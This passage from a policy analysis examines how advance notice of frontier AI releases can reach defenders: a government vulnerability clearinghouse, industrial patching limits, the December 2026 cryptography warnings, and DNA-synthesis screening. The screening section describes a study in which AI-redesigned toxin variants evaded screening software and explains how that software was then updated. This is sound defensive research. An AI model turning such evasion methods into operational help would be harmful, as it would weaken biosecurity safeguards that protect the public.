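A collection of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target. In July, officials were still building a way to distribute findings without leaking them. Luta Security, a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, notes that keys to CISA's cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. In November, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported a cyber incident at the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. Neither incident involved Gold Eagle, but a software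 maker could reasonably ask how the same organizations will protect information about its unpatched flaws.

Some companies may also worry that the government will hold back flaws they report for the NSA to use, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which helps run Gold Eagle. The NSA previously kept a flaw for its own use, and its exploit for that flaw led to WannaCry. A clear public promise that nobody will hold back a reported flaw for intelligence work would probably increase participation more than another statement about speed.

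By early December, the government had apparently not published any figures on the flaws Gold Eagle had received, merged or helped to fix. Anthropic's records are imperfect, but outsiders can use them to calculate and debate patch rates. The most useful figures for Gold Eagle would be the time between a flaw's submission and the first notice to its maintainer, and the share of reported flaws that have a patch.

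### When secrecy prevents a warning

Under section 3 of the executive order, the government's access to an unreleased model comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Developers have good reasons to want them, since release dates are commercially valuable and details of a model's capabilities could help attackers find weaknesses. But if an NSA or CISA official learns that next month's model can break into hospital networks, these requirements may prevent them from warning hospitals.

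A hospital chain chosen as a trusted partner would learn about the model directly, but the thousands of hospitals that aren't partners would have to wait for public advice.

In an earlier case, secrecy left the government itself without notice. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way processors do some work in advance in case a program needs it. The flaws could let one program read another's passwords. The chip makers spent seven months preparing fixes with a small group of operating-system and cloud companies. They didn't tell US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws when they became public in early January 2018. By then, Intel had reportedly told some Chinese customers. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws.

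The secrecy had benefits. Attackers aren't known to have used the flaws before the announcement, and several large cloud companies had protections ready. But officials had no time to prepare advice. The CERT Coordination Center, at the Carnegie Mellon institute that now hosts VINCE, also had no warning. It first recommended replacing the affected processors, which would have meant replacing much of the world's computer hardware, but soon recommended installing updates instead.

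The government is now less likely to find out late about an AI model, at least one made by a large US company. In December, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI told US officials about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before they told the public. The problem now is getting such warnings from officials to operators.

CISA could ask utilities to finish urgent patches and take remote-control panels off the internet by a certain date without revealing the model or flaw behind the request. But operators tend to ignore unexplained alerts, and if CISA sent them only before major releases, outsiders would soon work out that an alert meant a release was coming.

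CISA and developers would do better to settle this in the nondisclosure terms. For example, they could agree that CISA may give every infrastructure operator a rough date and a list of precautions two weeks before release, while keeping test results and unpatched flaws confidential. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely information may be shared. WaterISAC marked its bulletin on the directive "clear", so anyone could share it. Stricter markings limit information to a community, to an organization and its clients, or to named people.

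### Routing a warning

The Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress set up an early-warning coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. Developers of the largest models would have to report dangerous capabilities to the coordinator, and government testers and independent researchers could report them too. The coordinator would send each report to a working group led by the responsible agency, which would be CISA for attacks on infrastructure. A threat that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

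The office would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The annual cost is small compared with Glasswing's $100 million in credits, but it covers only sorting and forwarding reports, not acting on them.

The proposal dates from when Executive Order 14110 still required some reporting. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the current framework is voluntary. The choice of coordinator also looks worse since the Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because a developer may be reluctant to send bad news to the department that can stop its exports. The Federation listed CISA as an alternative, and suggested that the Software Engineering Institute could host the office if the government couldn't run it. Either could build on the relationships it already has through VINCE.

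A government coordinator could also handle some warnings about foreign models. It couldn't force a Chinese developer to report, but government testers could send it their results, such as those for Kimi K3.

Passing on a warning takes time, however. Suppose a developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA, which tells an industry group such as WaterISAC, which tells a utility. If each of the four transfers takes four days, the utility gets the warning on day 16. That leaves 14 days to prepare in a 30-day window, but the warning would have arrived after the public release of GPT-5.6, which had a 13-day preview. A coordinator should therefore decide in advance which warnings to send straight to operators, and have the text ready.

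The legal protections may also need to change. The 2015 act covers information about threats and vulnerabilities, but less clearly covers a developer's report that an unreleased model has learned to attack power grids. The Federation recommended similar protections for such reports, along with exemptions from public-records requests so that developers wouldn't fear losing trade secrets.

### Whether CISA can keep up

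CISA's workload has grown, but about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, left in the first half of 2025. The executive order's new hiring pathways may eventually help, but recruiting and vetting a specialist usually takes longer than any advance notice given so far. Butera said CISA could help other agencies check whether intruders had got in before a patch. If twenty agencies needed that help in the same three days, some would probably have to manage alone.

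CISA's leadership is also temporary. In November its acting director sent senior staff a memo on the agency's priorities, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. The White House was reorganizing its cyber policy staff that month. Reorganizations make it harder for a developer with an urgent warning to know whom to call.

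Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, reported that CISA would stop publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities at the end of September, after producing it since 2004. At September's rate, each list would have had about 3,500 entries, far more than any hospital could read. Dropping the list makes sense as long as small operators get a short, ranked one instead.

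It is less clear how much CISA can do with the models themselves. An official said in July that Gold Eagle would use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, but The Record's account doesn't show whether CISA's own analysts had the model, or when they got it. Without a model of this class, the analysts could still forward other people's findings, but they couldn't test which old flaws had become easier to exploit or record what an attack by the model looks like. Any agency that relied on Mythos 5 would presumably have lost it during the June export controls, in the middle of the 30 days the order allowed for setting up the clearinghouse.

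Agencies need much less capacity to issue public warnings. On 23 June the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could overtake existing cyber defenses within months. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reports that they urged governments and businesses to prepare quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already warned in May 2025 that attackers were exploiting flaws within days of their publication and that AI would almost certainly make attackers faster.

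The June warning reached everyone at once and required no nondisclosure agreement. But it came 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two weeks after the first release of Fable 5. An operator that acted on it immediately had about two months before the weights of GLM-5.3 were released. That was enough time to remove unneeded systems from the internet, require stronger logins and install overdue patches. If the agencies had issued it in April, operators would have had more than four months.

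## Defenses that take years to change

The two months between the Five Eyes warning and the release of GLM-5.3's weights probably weren't enough for a water utility to patch the computer that runs a pump. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organizations, including hospitals and water plants, had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. *Cyber chief* (2026), a statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts such attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years. Much of the equipment at such facilities stays in service for decades.

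### Why control equipment waits for a patch

In a factory or power station, a controller reads sensors and switches valves and motors many times a second. Installing new software on the controller usually requires a restart, which can stop the whole process, so operators save this work for planned shutdowns. American nuclear reactors, for example, normally stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months.

Suppose a plant shuts down every 18 months, and a patch is equally likely to come out on any day. The chance of a shutdown within 30 days of the patch's release is about 5%, and within 90 days about 16%. The average wait is nine months. If engineers need 60 days to test the patch first, the average wait grows to 11 months, and a 30-day head start is never long enough. The Verizon and Moody's medians cover many kinds of organizations, so a plant's own maintenance calendar is a better guide to when it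 can patch its controllers.

Engineers test patches so carefully because a bad one can injure someone. A patch that makes a gas valve close half a second late might pass every ordinary software test and still be dangerous. A plant can test the patch on a spare controller if it has one, but otherwise it may have to use part of the shutdown for testing.

Some safety equipment is also certified for one version of its software, so the maker has to show an assessor that a change is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't normally review routine security patches for medical devices before their release. But the maker still has to test them, and a hospital that installs its own fix on an infusion pump takes on the risk if the pump then gives the wrong dose.

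If a controller's maker no longer exists, there may be no patch. AI might help, since models can already examine compiled programs and could perhaps write a fix. Someone would still have to take responsibility for running the fix on a live machine. Most owners will prefer to shield the old controller until they can afford a new one.

### What operators can do in days

An operator that can't fix a controller can make it harder to reach, or limit the damage if someone reaches it. The times in this table are rough estimates.

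| Measure | Time needed | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect equipment from the internet | Hours to days | Routes through the office network, a supplier's laptop or a USB drive |
| Separate the plant's network from the office network | Days with existing firewalls, months for a redesign | Every connection the plant still needs, such as the one that sends production data to the office |
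| Restrict remote access | Days | Suppliers with valid accounts, if attackers break into the supplier |
| Watch for intrusion | Days if sensors are in place, otherwise months | Anything an attacker can do before someone responds |
| Rehearse manual operation | Days to weeks | The systems themselves, since this only limits the damage |

Restricting remote access is usually the best place to start. Adding a multi-factor login, the protection missing in the Colonial Pipeline attack, takes days and doesn't require changing the controllers. The attack also showed a limit of separating networks. The ransomware hit the company's business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. A plant that can't bill customers or schedule deliveries may have to stop even if its controllers are unaffected.

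Disconnecting machines from the internet doesn't stop a determined government either. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached offline machines, probably on USB drives.

Manual operation has worked in a real attack. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. But the attackers had also destroyed the software in some communications equipment, and control centers still weren't fully working more than two months later. Restoring power might have taken longer on a more automated grid with fewer crews.

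These measures also become harder to sustain over time. If a utility has 40 pump stations and each check takes half an hour including driving, checking them all once without remote monitoring takes 20 hours of work. Two operators can manage that for a week but probably not for nine months. The temporary protection has to last until the next shutdown, which may come long after attackers have the model. An operator should therefore use a warning to put up protections that staff can sustain and, at the same time, schedule the permanent repair for the next shutdown and order the parts.

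### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Cryptography is harder to change than a physical machine, which has one owner who can decide when to stop it. Almost every connected device uses the same few algorithms, and both ends of a connection have to support a new one.

When someone visits a bank's website, public-key cryptography lets the browser and the bank agree on a secret key over a public line, which is called key exchange, and uses a digital signature to prove that the site belongs to the bank. The older algorithms for both, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore standardized post-quantum replacements, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Organizations had expected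 to spend years switching.

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. NSA (2026) advised the owners of national security systems, which hold the government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the agency said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

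Britain's NCSC confirmed the finding a day later, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to use it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

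In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses are in the algorithms' mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They also withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders can't calculate how much notice officials had before the public warning.

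Both companies moved up their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They are allowing themselves up to seven months from the statement, even though they know exactly what the problem is, have excellent engineers and control much of their own software. A hospital without these advantages will take longer.

### Confusion about which algorithms were weak

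Anthropic published a different cryptographic result on 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning. It concerned lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and described a theoretical attack that has no practical effect today but lowered the company's long-term confidence in those standards. The two findings are unrelated, according to the joint statement, but for a few days it was easy to conclude that the NSA was hurrying everyone toward algorithms that AI had just weakened. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described the disclosure as messy and noted that the NSA hadn't announced any plan to abandon ML-KEM.

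Experts tried to work out what the government wouldn't say. Tsai (2026) collected some of their reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought, and that the attack didn't need a quantum computer. According to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source.

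None of this confirms that AI has cracked modern encryption, and experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that it had. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the guidance tells operators to remove certain algorithms but never describes them as broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems anyway.

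Withholding the methods is easy to defend, since nobody can patch a mathematical weakness everywhere in 90 days. Withholding the algorithms' names has a greater downside. Operators need to move to post-quantum algorithms whichever algorithm is weak, but the names would help them decide what to move first and which stopgaps to trust. For example, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA for systems that can't yet move, which makes sense if only elliptic curves are weak but would be wasted effort if the finding also affected RSA of that size. On the other hand, rival laboratories could use the names to decide where to point their models, and the joint statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs."

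Soghoian worries that fear will lead to something like the Y2K upgrade, but without the years of planning and testing, and that rushed changes will take down important systems. This is a danger particularly for hospitals and utilities, where an outage could do more harm in 2027 than an attack that only governments can carry out. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, which seems right for most organizations.

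### What a warning can change in a long migration

The NSA's first step is for operators to list every place they use public-key cryptography, including the signatures on device software. They then assess the risks and decide what to replace first. Organizations can start the list on the day of the warning, and many will find old systems they had forgotten.

One way to set the order comes from a rule of thumb by the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Information is at risk if

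$$x + y > z$$

where $x$ is how long it must stay secret, $y$ is how long the migration will take and $z$ is how long attackers need before they can break the old algorithm. Secrecy matters here because, as the NSA warns, adversaries already record encrypted traffic so that they can read it later.

Suppose attackers will be able to break the old algorithm in ten years ($z = 10$), and a clinic sends records that must stay secret for eight. Records it sends in the first two years are safe, because their secrecy period ends before the attack is possible. Records it sends with the old algorithm after that are exposed, so the clinic has two years to migrate. Records that must stay secret for 20 years are already at risk and should move first, though migration can't protect copies that someone has already recorded. If the December finding reduces $z$ to five years, the clinic is already late for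 its eight-year records as well.

Signatures cause a different problem, especially in industrial equipment. Many devices have their maker's public key stored in a chip and use it at startup to check that their software is genuine. If attackers can forge the maker's signature, the device will accept malicious software. The maker can't always replace the key with an update, because some chips store it permanently. The NSA warns that such equipment may need costly hardware replacement. In a power station, the replacement would also have to wait for a shutdown.

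The web is changing much faster. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates would get it without doing anything. But a few large services carry much of that traffic, so this doesn't mean 70% of devices are ready. The 70% figure also presumably refers to key exchange, since websites have been slower to adopt post-quantum signatures.

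Government deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption are still years away. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that a June executive order had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin instead give 2035 for the whole migration, but say the most important systems must switch key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) supports their version, describing a NIST report of 27 October that gives the same three years.

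That timetable lasted 37 days, until NIST (2026) issued a short statement on 3 December. By Soghoian's summary, NIST promised a more aggressive schedule soon. Britain kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that it wasn't optional. The warning has made some organizations start sooner and may bring deadlines forward, but even a 2028 deadline would be much further away than any head start developers have given so far.

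### Why HAWK cost so little to abandon

In July, AI had found a more damaging flaw in a different algorithm, with almost no consequences for the public. HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced on 28 July that researchers using Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened it. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, so a key that should take about $2^{128}$ steps to break, for example, would take about $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion times fewer. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

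HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They lost years of work, but nobody had to replace a device or shut down a plant, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

| Finding | Algorithms affected | In use? | Method public? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | A candidate signature scheme | No | Yes | Withdrawal the next day |
| Lattice research, 30 November | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Yes, and spreading | Yes | No change to the standards |
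| Undisclosed weaknesses, December | Some current algorithms | Yes | No | Faster migration, over years |

Anthropic could also publish the HAWK attack in full without putting anyone at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that this kind of attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. Outsiders can't check the December finding this way, so they have to rely on governments and the two companies.

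Green argued, in a passage Willison (2026) quoted, that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. That is true of candidates like HAWK but is becoming less true of ML-KEM, because each system that migrates to it is another that would have to change again if someone found a practical attack on lattices.

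Hybrid key exchange offers some insurance because it combines an old algorithm with a new one, and an attacker has to break both. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, says that NIST's October report confirmed a route to federal validation for it. But if the old algorithm is one of those in the December finding, the hybrid may be little stronger than the new algorithm alone.

The other precaution is to buy equipment that can change algorithms later. The NSA tells buyers to check for enough memory and processing power. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Hospitals and utilities don't have to follow this rule, but they could put the same requirement in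 their next order without knowing which of today's algorithms is weak.

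## Updating DNA-synthesis screening before a release

DNA-synthesis companies can update their screening software much faster than a power station can replace a chip. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, imagines these updates arriving regularly in the background, as Windows updates do, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He led a project that produced one such update after AI exposed a weakness in the screening software.

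Screening is useful because a biological design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, since an order shows both what the customer wants and who they are.

### How a company checks an order

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it. The customer sends a DNA-synthesis company the sequence of nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA, and says who they are and where to ship the order. The company typically ships a vial within days.

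Before making the DNA, the company uses software to compare the order with sequences of concern, mostly from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the usual rule, described in *Beyond sequence similarity*, the software flags an order if its closest match in a large database is a sequence of concern, and otherwise clears it. This works for known sequences and close variants, but it also flags harmless genes from regulated organisms. Governments list organisms and toxins rather than sequences, so the industry-backed Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium is compiling a shared list of what the software should catch.

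The customer check is a separate safeguard. The 2024 US framework required companies to verify both the person placing the order and their institution, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A university virologist may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but an unknown buyer with a home address probably doesn't.

When the software flags an order, an employee looks at the match and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. The company then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. Most flags are false alarms, and Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that reviewing them is expensive. But skipping the checks is risky. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recalls that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't vetted the purchase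 properly.

### The Microsoft study

In autumn 2023, Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Working only on a computer, they used freely available AI tools to design thousands of altered versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans. Synthesis companies, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then ran the sequences through their screening software. Nearly all the sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A White House biosecurity official who read the results at the workshop advised against distributing them.

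The researchers kept the report private and set up a small group modeled on the emergency teams that respond to software flaws. The group included synthesis companies, makers of screening software and IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on biosecurity standards. The researchers reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told safely.

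Fixing the software for ricin alone might have left other toxins undetected, so the group expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. heise online's *Study* reports that the test used more than 75,000 redesigned variants and four screening systems. The researchers used a computer to predict each variant's shape without making any of the variants, then scored how believable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original protein. They considered variants that scored well on both measures more likely to work.

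Before the update, results varied widely between tools. Wittmann said on Microsoft Research's podcast that in some cases a tool flagged barely any of the variants that scored well. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that after the update the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants judged more likely to work.

The 3% they missed is also an average, so a company with a weaker tool may miss more. An attacker who got past the software would still have to pass the customer check, produce the protein and find that it works, so the 3% isn't the chance that an attack would succeed. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes later laboratory tests with harmless proteins. They suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein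 that both keeps its function and gets past the updated software.

The dates show how long the work took.

| Date | Event | Time since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Microsoft researchers write the private report on ricin | |
| About July 2024 | The group tells synthesis companies worldwide and points them to the updated software | About 9 months |
| December 2024 | The group publishes a preprint | 13 to 14 months |
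| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) | 23 months |

Companies outside the original group therefore had about five months to install the update before the preprint and 15 months before the *Science* paper. This is good evidence that a small group with private warning can improve a shared defense before its weakness becomes public.

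This case is weaker evidence about advance notice of an AI model. The design tools were already free to download in 2023, so an attacker with the same idea could have used them throughout those nine months. Defenders kept their finding secret, much as in coordinated disclosure, but they had no lead time on the capability itself. With early access to an unreleased design tool, they could have done the same work before attackers had the tool.

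The study also doesn't show that 30 days would be enough, since the update took about nine times as long. The next update should be faster, because others can reuse much of the group's work on how to test the software, which proteins to choose and whom to trust. Nobody has yet published a case in which screeners went from a warning to a tested, widely installed update in a month.

The study's manuscript left out sensitive details, and *Science*'s peer reviewers asked for some of them. For each kind of data, the researchers considered whether publishing it would make misuse easier than it already was. They released more than they had in the preprint and divided the rest into tiers by risk. Anyone who wants the restricted data, methods or software has to apply through IBBIS, and a committee reviews each request. This lets screening companies and other researchers check the work without making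 the test sequences public. The arrangement has no end date, but it depends on IBBIS continuing to have the money and staff to review requests.

### Who has to screen

An update helps only at companies that screen their orders, and many aren't required to. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reported in 2024 that no country legally required screening. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has more than 40 members in 10 countries and represents most of the world market. Membership is voluntary, though, and an attacker would look for a supplier that hasn't joined.

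The United States replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screener. The screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

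The biggest improvement is that NIST will test screeners itself. The old framework relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. But the new policy won't be fully in force until October 2027, so it adds little protection against a model released this winter. NIST's duties also depend on funding. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money will arrive in time for the amount of work involved, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting.

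The policy doesn't cover purchases by privately funded companies, laboratories or individuals. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would also help DNA makers that already screen, because their competitors could no longer save money by skipping the checks.

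Rules elsewhere are at different stages. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* lists Britain, New Zealand and the European Union among the places that have put forward guidance or legislation. Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, noted in January that the European Commission had included screening in its planned biotechnology legislation. In July, *Closing the implementation gap* was still proposing a common EU framework for checking sequences and customers.

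American rules may also influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins argues that, even without a treaty, foreign companies could adopt screening to keep access to the US market. That incentive should work for a European company with many American university customers, but less well for one that sells only at home.

DNA-synthesis screening still has large gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which include more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers catching dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, the industry could meet both goals while up to 28% of suppliers either don't screen or fail the test.

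### Machines and split orders

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company ships the order. The new US policy requires these machines to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. An update to the screener would then apply to every connected machine at once.

The requirement doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it. These machines could stay in use for years after the screening software improves.

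Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that even when every supplier screens, someone could divide an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence. In their July 2026 study, Wittmann and colleagues tested part of this problem by cutting 5,505 sequences, most of them AI-redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments and running these through the four updated tools. Two tools still worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the length at which the US policy begins to apply. Newer versions of the other two performed better than the versions first tested.

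This is encouraging because the first two tools' update was not designed to detect fragments. But the test was easier than screening a real split order. The researchers used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, and they submitted all the fragments of a sequence together. Suppliers that receive one fragment each have much less information.

A screener that works for several suppliers could look for related orders across them, but it would need permission to combine information that customers often consider confidential. Getting that permission takes contracts and possibly new laws, which a company can't arrange in a few weeks, so suppliers that want this protection before a model's release would need to have the agreements in place already.

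### What a warning to screeners should contain

The 2023 report was useful because it came with thousands of examples that a company could run through its own software. A developer that wants screeners to act before a release should provide something similar:

- a description of what the model can do, specific enough to identify the affected proteins or organisms;
- a private set of test sequences, including harmless ones, and the results from current screening tools;
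- evidence of how likely the designs are to work, from computer predictions or safe laboratory tests;
- the planned release date, and whether people can already do the same thing with public tools;
- rules on who may see the data, and the name of a scientist who can answer questions.

The harmless sequences matter because an update can catch more threats just by flagging more orders. Suppose a company screens 10,000 orders a week, and an update raises the share it flags from 1% to 3%. At half an hour per review, the 200 extra reviews would take 100 hours a week, the work of two and a half full-time employees, and the company might reasonably switch the update off.

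The developer should send the warning to all makers of screening software at once. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi write that the weaknesses researchers usually study in these tools tend to be correlated, unlike typical software flaws, so a sequence that one tool misses may get past the others too. A second tool is therefore less valuable as a backup, but one good set of test sequences can help every maker. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium coordinates responses to such weaknesses and has already done so more than once.

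By contrast, a statement that a new model is "better at biology" gives screeners almost nothing to change. A chatbot might explain laboratory methods better than its predecessor without changing which DNA sequences are dangerous. The screening software already looks for those sequences, so the company has none to add. A slightly more detailed warning could still help with the customer check.

| What the developer reports | What screeners can do |
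|---|---|
| The model is better at biology | Install overdue updates; little else |
| The model helps untrained people with laboratory work | Check new customers more carefully and add reviewers |
| The model can redesign particular dangerous proteins, with test sequences | Test the software, update it and test it again |
| The model has identified a danger in sequences that aren't on the list | Ask experts to assess the evidence and add them if it holds up |

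Some developers could also provide a way to recognize their models' output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A screener with the right detector could examine marked orders more closely. The watermark wouldn't help with proteins from tools that don't add it, and anyone running an open-source tool could probably remove the watermarking step.

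The NSA's test won't produce such a warning, since it covers only cyber capabilities. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS wants to build a channel that AI developers can use before they publish to warn the people who have to respond. The channel would have to work with few people, since IFP counted fewer than 50 worldwide who work full-time on DNA-synthesis security.

Testing could also use up much of a short warning period. NIST has run monthly tests of screening tools since August 2025. An update that had to wait for the next test would be delayed by about two weeks on average, or half of a 30-day warning period. NIST could avoid this delay by running an extra test when a developer sends a warning, and by letting verified screeners install urgent updates before NIST finishes checking them.

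Even with a detailed warning, suppliers might not be able to update their screening software for some future models. Today's tools flag sequences that resemble known threats. If a model could design working proteins that barely resemble any known threat, screeners would need software that predicts what a sequence does. Wittmann and colleagues write that no such system is ready for use. Current design models seem largely unable to produce such proteins. If a developer found that its new model could, suppliers would have to rely mainly on checks on customers, and the developer would have a strong reason to delay the release.

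## Preparing health agencies and medical countermeasures

If a dangerous order gets past the screeners, hospitals, public health laboratories and vaccine makers have to limit the harm. They have no formal place in the US early-access process, since Executive Order 14409 defines covered models by cyber capability alone. The White House text doesn't name any health agency in the section on early access, though the officials in charge can include others. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggested that similar arrangements could follow for biological and chemical threats. For now, a warning about a model's biological capabilities has to reach health agencies some other way.

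### Who would be told

In the United States, advance warning for health agencies would most likely start with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Developers let CAISI test models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it doesn't list any specific biological tests. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security).

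The taskforce's subjects include chemical and biological security, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. When it began in November 2024, its only member from the health department was the National Institutes of Health, which mostly funds and carries out research. The founding members didn't include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which alerts doctors and state laboratories, or the Food and Drug Administration, which authorizes tests and vaccines. More than 10 agencies had joined by May 2026, but NIST doesn't name the newer ones or explain how testers would pass a worrying result to someone who can send an alert. The Federation of American Scientists' early-warning proposal would have given that job to a working group on biological weapons.

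The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CAISI to develop its national security tests with security agencies and research institutions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised this in its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, but had also wanted CAISI to be required to prioritize biosecurity.

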